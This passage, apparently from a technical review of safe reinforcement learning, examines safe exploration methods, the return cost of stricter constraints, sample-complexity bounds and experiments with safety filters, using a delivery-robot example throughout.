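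If rain can raise the water to 40 cm, the list is wrong, and the robot may not find out until it sinks. Uncertainty sets in robust constrained Markov decision processes have the same weakness. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an incorrect list can still keep the agent safe if its worst outcome is at least as dangerous as the real one.

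*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* uses probabilities instead of a list. The agent can see unsafe states a few steps away and estimates the probability that an action will lead to one. It also estimates how uncertain this probability is, so it can avoid actions whose risk it knows little about. However, it updates its belief about an action in a given state only by taking that action there. Before the first attempt, the estimate depends entirely on the initial belief, and an overly optimistic belief could lead the agent into an unsafe state.

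### Smoothness

If similar actions in similar states have similar results, an agent can learn about an untried action from similar ones it has already tried. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) uses this assumption to calculate which states an untried action could lead to.

Suppose a robot is on a path that ends at a ledge after 4.5 metres. A certain push has taken it from 3.0 to 4.0 metres, and from 3.4 to 4.4 metres. The designer knows that changing the starting point shifts the end point by at most 1.5 times as much. If the robot makes the same push from 3.2 metres, the first result implies that it will stop between 3.7 and 4.3 metres, and the second implies between 4.1 and 4.7. It must therefore stop between 4.1 and 4.3 metres. Bıyık and colleagues would allow the push if the robot knew how to return from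 every point in that range to a set of states the designer had declared safe in advance.

A patch of ice at 3.2 metres could violate the smoothness assumption and send the robot over the ledge, even though both earlier pushes ended safely. A designer who is unsure of the limit of 1.5 can choose a larger one. The conclusion then stays valid, but the range is wider and the robot learns more slowly.

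Smoothness also gives an agent little information about situations far from its data. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proved this with two equally smooth environments. An agent faces T unfamiliar situations, all at distance T from the one where it knows acting is beneficial. In each situation it can act or abstain, and abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing. In one environment, acting always earns 1. In the other, it earns 1 minus L times the situation's distance from the known one.

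With L = 1 and T = 100, acting earns either 1 or −99. If the two environments are equally likely, an agent that acts even once loses at least 49.5 on average compared with the best choice, and one that never acts loses 50. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore acts only within a limited distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting where the results indicate harm.

### Analogies

An agent can sometimes learn about a dangerous state from states that are not close to it in any ordinary sense. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), receives a function that matches each result on the practice rope with one on the high rope, and a limit on how much the probabilities of matched results can differ.

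Suppose this limit is 0.01, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.04. If practice shows that a step causes a fall with probability at most 0.02, the same step on the high rope causes one with probability at most 0.03. Since this is below 0.04, a fall from that step must be impossible. Without a known minimum probability, no finite amount of practice could rule out a rare fall. ASE also needs an initial safe set and familiar counterparts for the actions on the way back.

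In two simulated environments, ASE never reached an unsafe state. Three ordinary exploration methods, which used the same analogies to learn but not to avoid danger, reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average. But the analogies suited these environments. If strong wind affects only the high rope, a step that was safe during practice could be fatal there.

### Demonstrations and known safe policies

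Demonstrations show that certain actions did no harm in certain states. To infer anything about other states, the agent has to assume that they resemble the demonstrated ones. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández store demonstrated states and treat a new state as known if it is close enough to one of them. In known states, the agent adds small random changes to the demonstrated actions. In unknown states, it follows a baseline policy that the designer believes is safe. Without the random changes, the agent would stay safe but learn nothing new. Larger changes help it discover more but also increase the risk.

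*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* objects that neighbouring states can differ greatly in safety, as at the edge of a cliff. Demonstrations also may not show why they were safe. If drivers crossed the ford only in dry weather and the log did not record the water level, the robot might learn that it could always cross.

A known safe policy is more useful than a fixed set of demonstrations because it can take over in new situations. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the safe policy takes over whenever the learned model is too uncertain to show that the planned action is safe, even if that action would have been harmless. This protection fails if the policy takes over too late or in a state from which it cannot recover.

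Knowing that one policy is safe does not show that any other is, but it can allow some exploration if harm is bounded and the safe policy's expected cost is below the budget. With a budget of 0.01 per episode, a safe policy with an expected cost of 0.004 and a maximum cost of 1, the agent could try an unknown policy in about 0.6% of episodes. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent runs only the known safe policy during an initial estimation phase and then, with high probability, explores without violations. If the possible harm has no upper limit, even trying an unknown policy in one episode in a million could exceed the budget.

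### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows the ford would give different advice in the two environments, so the robot could tell them apart without entering the water. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks for such help and gradually becomes self-sufficient. In each state, it chooses a provisional action and looks for the nearest state in which the mentor has recommended that action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the advice. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its provisional choices.

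This relies on a form of smoothness called *local generalization*. If the agent applies the mentor's advice from a state at distance x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step falls by at most Lx compared with asking the mentor again. With L = 0.01 and x = 0.5, the chance falls by at most half a percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as runs get longer, the agent's total added risk relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. But the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

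The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem. They give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly apply the advice for the 3 mm spot to the 3.1 mm spot. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so bad advice can still lead to disaster.

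Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

### How far a safe region can grow

Yang and colleagues combine a set of possible models with smoothness, and ask how much of an environment an agent can explore without ever breaking a constraint. They call the region it can use a *feasible zone*, which is a safe set that specifies actions as well as states and stays safe whichever of the possible models is correct. For environments without randomness, exploration repeats three steps:

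1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current set of possible outcomes.
2. Try every action in the zone, to learn exactly where each one leads.
3. Use smoothness to rule out outcomes elsewhere that are inconsistent with these results.

The zone can only grow while the uncertainty shrinks, and with finitely many states and actions, the process eventually reaches an *equilibrium*, at which neither can improve. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless the agent rules out some outcome outside it. All new data come from inside the zone, so growth depends on an assumption, such as smoothness, that connects the inside of the zone to the outside.

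At equilibrium, the agent may still avoid safe actions. The table shows how much of the true maximum zone the algorithm reached in three simulated control tasks. In the double integrator, pushes change an object's velocity, and its position and velocity must stay within limits.

| Task and initial knowledge | Share of true maximum zone reached |
|---|---|
| Double integrator, standard settings | 100% |
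| Double integrator, smoothness limit 10% too high | 100% |
| Double integrator, smoothness limit 16% too high | 1% |
| Double integrator, exact model only at the rest point | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, standard settings | 52% |
| Pendulum, exact model in a larger initial region | 63% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 96% |

The standard settings for the double integrator and the pendulum included an exact model of a small region around the rest point. Without enough initial knowledge, exploration stopped almost immediately. The algorithm may also have contributed to the shortfall on the pendulum, since it only approximates the third step because the exact version is too hard to compute.

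A smoothness limit that is too high can stop exploration early, but one that is too low can lead the agent to rule out the actual outcome and enter a dangerous state. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high limit and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, without going below the true value. Data from inside the zone can show that a limit is too low, but not that it is high enough outside, because two environments can match inside the zone while one changes much more abruptly beyond it. The designer therefore needs prior knowledge to choose the limit.

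## What stricter guarantees cost in principle

A stricter constraint may lower the best achievable return, even when the designer knows exactly how the environment works. The *price of a guarantee* is the best return under a weaker constraint minus the best return under a stricter one. Both returns are those of the best possible policies, so the price does not depend on how well any algorithm learns.

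A stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable return if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the weaker one, because the best policy under the stricter constraint is then also available under the weaker one. This assumes that the environment, the reward and the kinds of policy allowed are the same in both cases.

A stricter guarantee does not always reduce the best achievable return. In the left-or-right example by Castellano and colleagues, the best policy averages a return of 5 whether the limit of five units of damage applies to the average or to every episode. An agent that cannot remember past damage, though, can meet the limit in every episode only by never going left, which reduces its return from 5 to 0. In a variant where each move left does damage only with probability 0.6, the best average return is 8.3 under either limit. The policy that respects the limit in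 every episode always earns at least 5, while a memoryless policy that respects it only on average earns nothing in about 11% of episodes.

### Two roads, with and without a safe way to handle ice

The delivery robot has a budget of 0.01, and damage costs 1, so requiring the budget to hold with probability one forbids all damage. If the robot can brake on ice, this requirement lowers its best return from 9.9 to 9.8.

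Now suppose that braking does not work and every trip that meets ice causes damage but still earns the full 10. A robot with an average budget can take the short road on half its trips, for a return of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. To rule out damage, it must always take the long road, which earns 6. This lowers the return by 2, twenty times as much as before, although ice is just as common and just as harmful.

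The table shows how the return lost by allowing no damage changes with the frequency of ice. Each entry is the best return under the average budget minus the best return without any damage.

| Trips with ice on the short road | Robot can brake | Ice always causes damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 − 9.0 = 0.1 | 6.4 − 6 = 0.4 |
| 2% | 9.9 − 9.8 = 0.1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 1% | 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
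| 0.1% | 10 − 9.99 = 0.01 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

If the robot can brake, protecting against very rare ice barely reduces its average return, because it only has to change its behaviour on the few trips where it meets ice. If it cannot brake, it has to avoid the short road on every trip, however unlikely ice is. At an ice frequency of 0.1%, it then gives up 4,000 units of return for each unit of damage it prevents, compared with 10 if it can brake. A guarantee with probability one is therefore most attractive where even the rare states offer a safe action. Where they don't, better brakes or an ice forecast may help more than a better algorithm.

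A Lagrangian method gives a lower bound on the return that would be lost by tightening the budget. Its multiplier λ is the slope of the curve of best return against budget, and this curve never gets steeper as the budget grows. Reducing the budget from d to zero therefore lowers the best return by at least λd. With d = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for the robot that can brake, where λ is 10, and 2 for the one that cannot, where λ is 200. Both bounds equal the actual loss because the curve is a straight line between a budget of zero and 0.01.

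### Can a stricter constraint earn more?

Ma and colleagues claim a result that seems to contradict the argument above. One of their theorems implies that if expected cost is limited from each feasible starting state, as in FAC, the best return is at least as high as under the usual limit on average cost across starting states.

But another theorem in the same paper shows that if all starting states are feasible, every policy that satisfies the per-state constraint also satisfies the average one. In that case, the per-state constraint cannot allow a higher return, so both theorems can hold only if the best returns under the two constraints are equal.

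Limiting the cost in every starting state, rather than on average across them, can lower the best achievable return. Suppose an agent has two equally likely starting states and a cost budget of 1, and can incur any cost from 0 to 2 in either state. Each unit of cost earns 10 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the budget applies on average, the agent should incur a cost of 2 in the first state and none in the second, for an average return of 10. If the limit is 1 in each state, the best average return is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

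The theorem avoids this contradiction by assuming that return is concave, and cost convex, across starting states as well as policies. For cost, this means that under any policy, the expected cost from a state halfway between two others is at most the average of theirs. But the proof also assumes that the policy can fit any function of the state, so a policy could act safely in two states and dangerously in the one halfway between them. Both assumptions can hold together only if the agent's choices have practically no effect on cost. In that case neither constraint rules out any policy, and the best return is the same under both.

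The proof also relies on a false lemma, which states that minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a concave function. The result is convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x². Correcting the lemma reverses an inequality that the proof needs.

Ma and colleagues argue informally that a separate multiplier for each state gives more flexibility and therefore better policies. However, the multipliers in the dual problem minimize the Lagrangian's maximum over policies. Per-state multipliers can all be equal, so letting them differ can only lower this minimum or leave it unchanged. If there is no duality gap, the minimum equals the best achievable return, which again cannot be higher under the per-state constraint.

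The per-state constraint can allow a higher return than the constraint on average cost if some starting states are infeasible, because Ma and colleagues exempt those states from the limit. Suppose the budget is 10, and one start in ten leads to an unavoidable cost of 50. Those starts contribute 5 to the average, so the others can average only about 5.6. The per-state constraint allows 10 for each of the others, so it is no longer the stricter of the two.

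Although FAC had low returns on the Safety Gym tasks, it had the highest return on three speed-limit tasks. On the Ant task, for example, its return was 2,121, compared with 2,017 for the next best method. These higher returns do not support the theorem, because FAC builds on the off-policy algorithm SAC, while the methods it was compared with are all on-policy. A better learning algorithm can get a higher return by coming closer to its own optimum, even if that optimum is lower.

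### What a perfect safety filter preserves

A stricter guarantee may have further drawbacks when the designer lacks complete knowledge. The agent needs data to learn, finding the best policy takes computation, and the agent may avoid harmless actions because it is uncertain which ones are safe. A theorem about safety filters helps to separate these drawbacks from the reward that would be lost even with complete knowledge.

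*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the common belief that a safety filter limits how well an agent can eventually perform. The paper considers environments with failure states that the agent must never enter. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the largest safe set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

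The agent trains with the filter switched on, as if the filter were part of the environment. Oh and colleagues prove that it never fails during training, that any algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges here, and that the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The last result follows from two observations:

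1. Whatever a policy proposes, the filter lets only safe actions through. Every filtered policy therefore behaves like some policy that never fails, and earns the same return.
2. A policy that never leaves the safe set proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves alone. Its return is therefore also available in the filtered environment.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the largest safe set, the environment does not change over time, rewards are bounded, and the filter uses exactly the largest safe set. If the filter's set is too large, it may let dangerous actions through, and the first observation fails. If the set is too small, the filter blocks some harmless actions, so the second observation fails and the agent may lose return.

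Oh and colleagues conclude that the apparent trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. This is true relative to the best policy that never fails, the only baseline in their theorem. They describe their setting as the limiting case of a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero, so their result does not recover the reward lost by reducing the budget to zero. With a perfect filter, the delivery robot can learn to earn 9.8 if it can brake and 6 if it cannot. An average budget would allow 9.9 and 8 respectively, and the robot could earn 10 without any constraint.

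Suppose the robot's brakes work on ice, but the designer cannot verify this and the filter blocks the short road. The robot then earns 6, which is 3.9 less than under the average budget. The guarantee itself accounts for only 0.1 of that loss. The other 3.8 comes from incomplete knowledge, and testing the brakes could recover it.

The filter also has to stay on after training. If the robot proposes to keep going on ice, the filter makes it brake instead. Proposing to brake has the same result, so training gives the robot no incentive to prefer braking. If the company removed the filter, the robot might keep going every time.

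Computing a perfect filter is rarely possible. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the robots in Safety-Gymnasium have observations with more than 40 dimensions. They therefore used neural networks to approximate the filter in their experiments.

### How much more data strict compliance needs

Adding constraints does not by itself make learning much harder. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on the number of samples an agent needs to get within a small ε of the best return while exceeding each budget by at most ε. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. In a problem with 100 states, four actions and 100 steps, going from one constraint to 100 raises the bound by about 21%, at 95% confidence.

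Requiring the learned policy to meet the budget exactly is much more demanding. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two goals for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state from a simulator. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may exceed the budget by ε. Under *strict feasibility*, its expected cost must be within the budget. In both cases its return must be within ε of the best. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

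relaxed: SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

strict: SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²]

Here ζ, the *Slater constant*, is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest policy. The relaxed bound is the same as the bound for unconstrained learning. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that the hardest problems need as many samples as the strict bound gives.

The extra factor comes from the need for a safety margin:

1. The algorithm's cost estimates are uncertain, so it has to aim for a budget of d − Δ to be confident of staying within d.
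2. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so returns are at most 1/(1 − γ). Since the curve of best return against budget never bends upwards, lowering the budget by Δ reduces the best return by at most Δ / [(1 − γ)ζ].
3. To keep this loss below ε, the margin Δ can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. The cost estimates must be at least that accurate, and replacing ε with this smaller error in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

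With γ = 0.99, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility when ζ = 10, and about 10,000 times as many when ζ = 1. Because cost is never negative, ζ cannot exceed the budget, so strictly meeting a small budget takes especially many samples. At a budget of zero, ζ is zero and the formula gives no finite number. An algorithm then needs another kind of information, such as a list of every possible outcome.

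*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) finds the same gap for an agent that has to reach states by acting, without a simulator that can place it in any state. For episodes of H steps, its sample complexity bounds are SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. In both papers, strict feasibility limits only the expected cost, so individual episodes may exceed the budget.

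### Staying within limits while learning

These bounds count the samples needed to find a good final policy and do not require every policy tried along the way to meet the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that requirement. The agent starts with a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is known to be below the budget d. It repeats this policy until a deliberately high estimate of the policy's cost falls below (d + c⁰)/2. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return among those whose high cost estimates are within budget.

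With high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The total return lost over K episodes, compared with always running the best policy within budget, grows roughly as

H³ · √(S³AK) / (d − c⁰)

This total, called *regret*, grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Its bound includes a factor of H/(d − c⁰) that is absent from similar bounds for earlier algorithms that allowed violations. With 100-step episodes, this factor is 20 if the known policy's cost is 5 below the budget, and 1,000 if it is 0.1 below. These are upper bounds, so the true losses may be smaller.

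The first phase can be very long. In a problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps, where d − c⁰ is 1, the formulas would keep the agent on its original policy for more than 100 million episodes at 95% confidence. Much of this delay occurs because the cautious estimates must hold in the worst possible environment of that size. If the agent knows only that a policy with cost c⁰ exists, but not what it is, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed amount however long training lasts.

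Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, limit the cost of every step, again with high probability over the whole of training. They also prove that the regret of any safe algorithm in their setting can be as high as the larger of

dₓH√K / (16√2) and H / (24Δ²)

where dₓ is the number of features that describe a transition. Δ is the gap between the limit and the cost of known safe behaviour, less an allowance for differences between possible next states. With H = 100 and Δ = 0.01, the second term is about 41,700. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so this is as much as the agent could earn in 417 perfect episodes. The second term does not grow with K, however, so in a long enough run the first term is larger. Shi and colleagues' own algorithm has a regret bound proportional to √K/Δ, and their lower bound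 leaves open whether the loss in long runs must depend on Δ at all.

Their guarantee requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The agent starts with a safe way to complete an episode and a list of every state each action could lead to. Shi and colleagues explain that an incorrect list can cause a permanent loss. If it wrongly includes a dangerous state, the agent will never try the action, even if that action is the best one. If this forces the delivery robot to take a detour that reduces its return by 1 unit per trip, it will lose a million units over a million trips, whereas a loss that grew as √K would be 1,000 times some constant.

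### When the best policy is hard to compute

With known transition probabilities and an expected-cost budget, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. This is not true in general when every episode must stay within budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies *anytime constraints*, which require the cost so far to stay within budget at every step, with probability one. If costs are never negative, an anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total cost. If costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, the anytime constraint is stricter, because the car must not run out of fuel before it reaches the petrol station.

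McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or skips one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost.

Suppose a delivery robot has a daily limit of 10 units of battery charge and three optional deliveries. One uses 6 units and earns 12, and the other two each use 5 units and earn 9. If the limit applied only to average use, the robot could make the first delivery every day and one of the others on 80% of days, for an average return of 12 + 0.8 × 9 = 19.2. But it would use 11 units on the days it made two deliveries. To stay within 10 units every day, it should skip the first delivery and make the other two, which earns 18, or 1.2 less. The strict limit also makes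 planning harder, because the robot has to compare combinations of deliveries, and the number of combinations can double with each additional delivery. Under the average limit, it can choose deliveries in order of return per unit of charge and randomize the last one to use the remaining charge.

The best return under the strict limit can also change abruptly. With 9.99 units of charge instead of 10, the robot can make only one delivery, and the best return drops from 18 to 12. Under the average limit, it drops only from 19.2 to about 19.18. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best return under an anytime constraint is a discontinuous function of the budget, so reducing the budget slightly for safety can greatly reduce the best return.

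Guarantees that hold with probability less than one can also be hard to compute. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the same knapsack construction to show that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard. Some strict guarantees, however, are not hard to compute. With a budget of zero and finitely many states, a planner can remove all unsafe actions and then solve an ordinary problem. If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, an episode of H steps has at most H + 1 possible totals, so adding the total to the state keeps the problem manageable.

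For costs that can take many values, McMahan and Zhu round the running total. Their exact method took about a minute on a knapsack problem with 15 steps, while a version that could exceed the budget by up to 10% took two seconds with 100 steps. To ensure that the budget is never exceeded, the designer can run the approximate version with a smaller budget. The robot with 10 units of charge would then plan with about 9.1 and earn a return of 12, instead of the 18 it would earn with the exact method. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, the losses from this approach were small. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later gave an efficient algorithm for approximating the best deterministic policy under expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints.

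The stricter but more tractable safety requirement that Moldovan and Abbeel used also produced policies that were usually random and sometimes wandered about without exploring much. Whenever such a policy proposed several actions, they therefore had the agent take the safest one.

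## What stricter guarantees cost in experiments

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate how much return the delivery robot loses under a guarantee. This calculation isn't possible for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks because the best return under each constraint is unknown, so researchers train policies under a strict constraint and measure their return.

### Eleven methods and a budget of zero

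Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, with ten other methods that had a budget of zero. Five of the seven tasks involved navigation at level 2, the hardest level. The other two limited the speed of simulated bodies, the Hopper and the Swimmer. Each method trained five times on each task, for 20 million steps per run.

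The comparison uses two measures. One is the share of episodes without any violation. The other, the *safe return*, is the average return over all episodes, with the return set to zero for any episode that had a violation. The table gives both for five of the methods.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 99% / 7.5 | 99% / 0.96 | 81% / 11 | 86% / 7.5 | 75% / 7.1 |
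| PointPush2 | 79% / 0.33 | 77% / −1.2 | 78% / −0.49 | 59% / −0.29 | 67% / 0.12 |
| CarPush2 | 71% / 0.38 | 93% / −1.3 | 89% / −0.19 | 65% / −0.13 | 47% / −0.01 |
| PointGoal2 | 68% / 1.6 | 86% / −1.3 | 79% / 0.09 | 47% / 1.3 | 15% / 0.95 |
| CarGoal2 | 66% / 1.4 | 82% / −0.73 | 75% / 0.23 | 45% / 1.2 | 15% / 0.93 |
| Hopper speed limit | 100% / 860 | 100% / 880 | 60% / 72 | 58% / 510 | 72% / 1,000 |
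| Swimmer speed limit | 98% / 48 | 99% / −3.8 | 33% / 1.3 | 57% / 18 | 90% / 34 |

On PointGoal2, C-TRPO completed the highest share of episodes without a violation, 88%, and CPO completed 86%. Their ordinary returns were −2.5 and −1.5, so the robot tended to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO completed 68% without a violation and had a return of 2.4, while CUP completed only 15% and had a return of 7.2. SB-TRPO still had an average cost of 18 per episode, or about 56 per episode with a violation.

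The safe return can mislead when returns are negative, because a violation then improves the score by replacing a negative return with zero. It also combines how often a policy was safe with how well it performed when it was. Dividing the safe return by the share of violation-free episodes gives the average return in those episodes. On PointGoal2, this was about 2.4 with SB-TRPO and 6.3 with CUP, though CUP's few safe episodes may have had easy layouts.

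On the Hopper task, policies trained with SB-TRPO and CPO stayed within the speed limit in nearly every episode and had returns of 860 and 880, respectively. The C-TRPO policy also stayed within the limit, but its return was 4.2.

### Raising the budget to 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the methods on four of the tasks with a budget of 15. Results for two of those tasks appear below, again with the share of violation-free episodes first and the safe return second.

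| Method | CarCircle2, budget 0 | CarCircle2, budget 15 | PointGoal2, budget 0 | PointGoal2, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 54% / 8.3 | 86% / −1.3 | 69% / 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 97% / 0.54 | 69% / 11 | 88% / −2.2 | 66% / 1.2 |
| RCPO | 90% / 10 | 61% / 9.4 | 85% / −0.01 | 71% / 1.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 44% / 6.8 | 79% / 0.09 | 82% / −0.18 |

On the Swimmer task, all four methods had violations in more than 99% of episodes under the larger budget. This is expected of a policy that uses its budget a little at a time, since one step over the limit is enough for an episode to count as having a violation.

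Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, the larger budget made policies much less safe without substantially improving reward. On CarCircle2, the results for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian fit this conclusion, but CPO's safe return rose about ninefold and C-TRPO's about twentyfold. On Swimmer, the safe return can't show whether the conclusion holds, because it counts almost every episode as zero.

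### Why a measured loss is not the price

On CarCircle2, CPO's violation-free episodes earned about 15.4 on average with a budget of 15, and about 1.0 with a budget of zero. Most of this 14.4 difference is probably not due to the stricter safety requirement.

On the same task, 99% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations, and those episodes earned about 7.6, so at least 6.6 of CPO's loss was avoidable. In videos of the trained policies, CPO's robot drove back and forth near the centre of the circle, having never fully learned that driving around the circle earns reward. Safety may not require losing the remaining 7.8 either. Under the larger budget, more than half of CPO's episodes had no violations, and those episodes earned 15.4 on average, so a robot can earn that much safely on this task. A robot that had to be safe every time would probably need to stay a little further from the boundary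 and would earn somewhat less.

In general, let W* and S* be the best possible returns under the weaker and the stricter constraint, and let W and S be the returns of the policies that training actually finds. Then

W − S = (W* − S*) + (S* − S) − (W* − W)

The first bracket is the return given up for the guarantee. The second is how far the strictly trained policy falls short of the optimum under its constraint, and the third is the same shortfall under the weaker constraint. If strict constraints make training harder, the measured loss W − S overstates the return given up for the guarantee. It can also understate it, because a policy that still commits violations may achieve a higher return than S*.

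The shortfall under the strict constraint comes from failed optimisation, as with CPO's robot, and from excess caution, where a method enforces more than the designer asked for. When a filter blocks the short road because nobody has verified the delivery robot's brakes, the constraint itself lowers the return by 0.1 and excess caution lowers it by another 3.8. If training then reaches a return of 5.5 instead of 6, failed optimisation adds 0.5 to the loss.

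Several of Wagner and colleagues' other results suggest that failed optimisation, and not only the constraint, held reward down. They measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. On CarCircle2, the angle was mostly 90 degrees or more for CPO and C-TRPO, so most of their updates made no progress on reward. For SB-TRPO it was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees. Under the same constraint, switching SB-TRPO's advantage estimates from sampled returns to a learned critic raised its safe return on PointGoal2 from 1.6 to 5.0 and lowered its share of violation-free episodes from 68% to 51%. On a button-pressing task, reward and safety were both still improving in a run 125% longer than the original, so the original run had not reached the best reward the constraint allows.

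On the Hopper task, CUP had an ordinary return of 1,400 and exceeded the speed limit on an average of 0.43 steps per episode. Its return in violation-free episodes was about 1,390, so exceeding the limit added little to its return. Keeping to the limit therefore probably explains little of the gap of roughly 500 between CUP and the two fully compliant methods.

SB-TRPO's ordinary return on CarPush2 was 0.53, compared with 7.5 for Papadopoulos and Vouros's human demonstrators and 1.5 for unconstrained SAC. The humans had no violations. If the two studies used the same rewards, most of the gap between SB-TRPO and the humans comes from the difficulty of learning to push the box, with or without a constraint.

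### Training behind a safety filter

In theory, a perfect safety filter does not lower the best return available to a policy that must never fail. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters with the Car robot on two simplified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The robot had to reach a fixed goal in a walled square with four pillars in the first task, and circle quickly without crossing a wall in the second. Only the robot's starting position varied.

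The first filter was *rollout-based*. Before each action, it simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. It allowed the action if the robot could stop without a collision; otherwise, the fallback policy took over. The second filter used only a learned function that estimated whether an action was safe. An ordinary SAC agent trained with each filter. The comparison also included CPO and an SAC agent without a filter, whose episodes ended at the first violation.

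Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, both filtered agents matched the return of unfiltered SAC. CPO had a lower return after the same number of steps, but it caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it until its return stopped improving, so a shorter comparison would have made its slow learning look like a permanent loss.

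On the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned *more* than every other agent, even after CPO had converged. A constraint cannot raise the best possible return, so the unfiltered agent must have earned less than it could have. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the robot from wasting experience on crashes into the wall, because the reward for speed near the circle encourages driving that leads to crashes.

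The experimental setup helped the rollout-based filter a great deal. The filter made its predictions with the same simulator the robot trained in, so they had no model error. Standing still was always safe in these tasks, but it wouldn't be for a car on a motorway or a helicopter in the air. The fallback policy had also trained for two million steps beforehand, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the task itself. The violation counts cover only the task training, but for a real robot, any damage done while the fallback policy was learning would count too.

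For the learned filter, Oh and colleagues tried a range of safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real system the trials themselves would cause violations.

### Shields with known and estimated risks

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows a small, fixed probability of violation instead of none. Its method, *recovery-based shielding*, trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. Before each action, the shield estimates this probability if the action is taken and the backup policy then takes over. If the estimate is above the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead.

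An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates risk by assuming the agent will keep behaving as it does now, which can make the method overcautious. If the delivery robot still tends to push on when it meets ice, the short road looks dangerous. RECREG would assume that the robot brakes, so it would still allow the robot to take that road.

RECREG has three versions. The first is given the transition probabilities and can guarantee safety from the start of training. The second estimates them from experience, and its guarantee applies only after enough visits to every state-action pair. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each pair needs (H/ε)² visits times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε is the permitted error in the risk. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is ten billion visits per pair. The third version learns the risk directly, and its proof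 applies only in the limit of unlimited training.

On small tasks with finitely many states, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger environments. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often obtained less reward.

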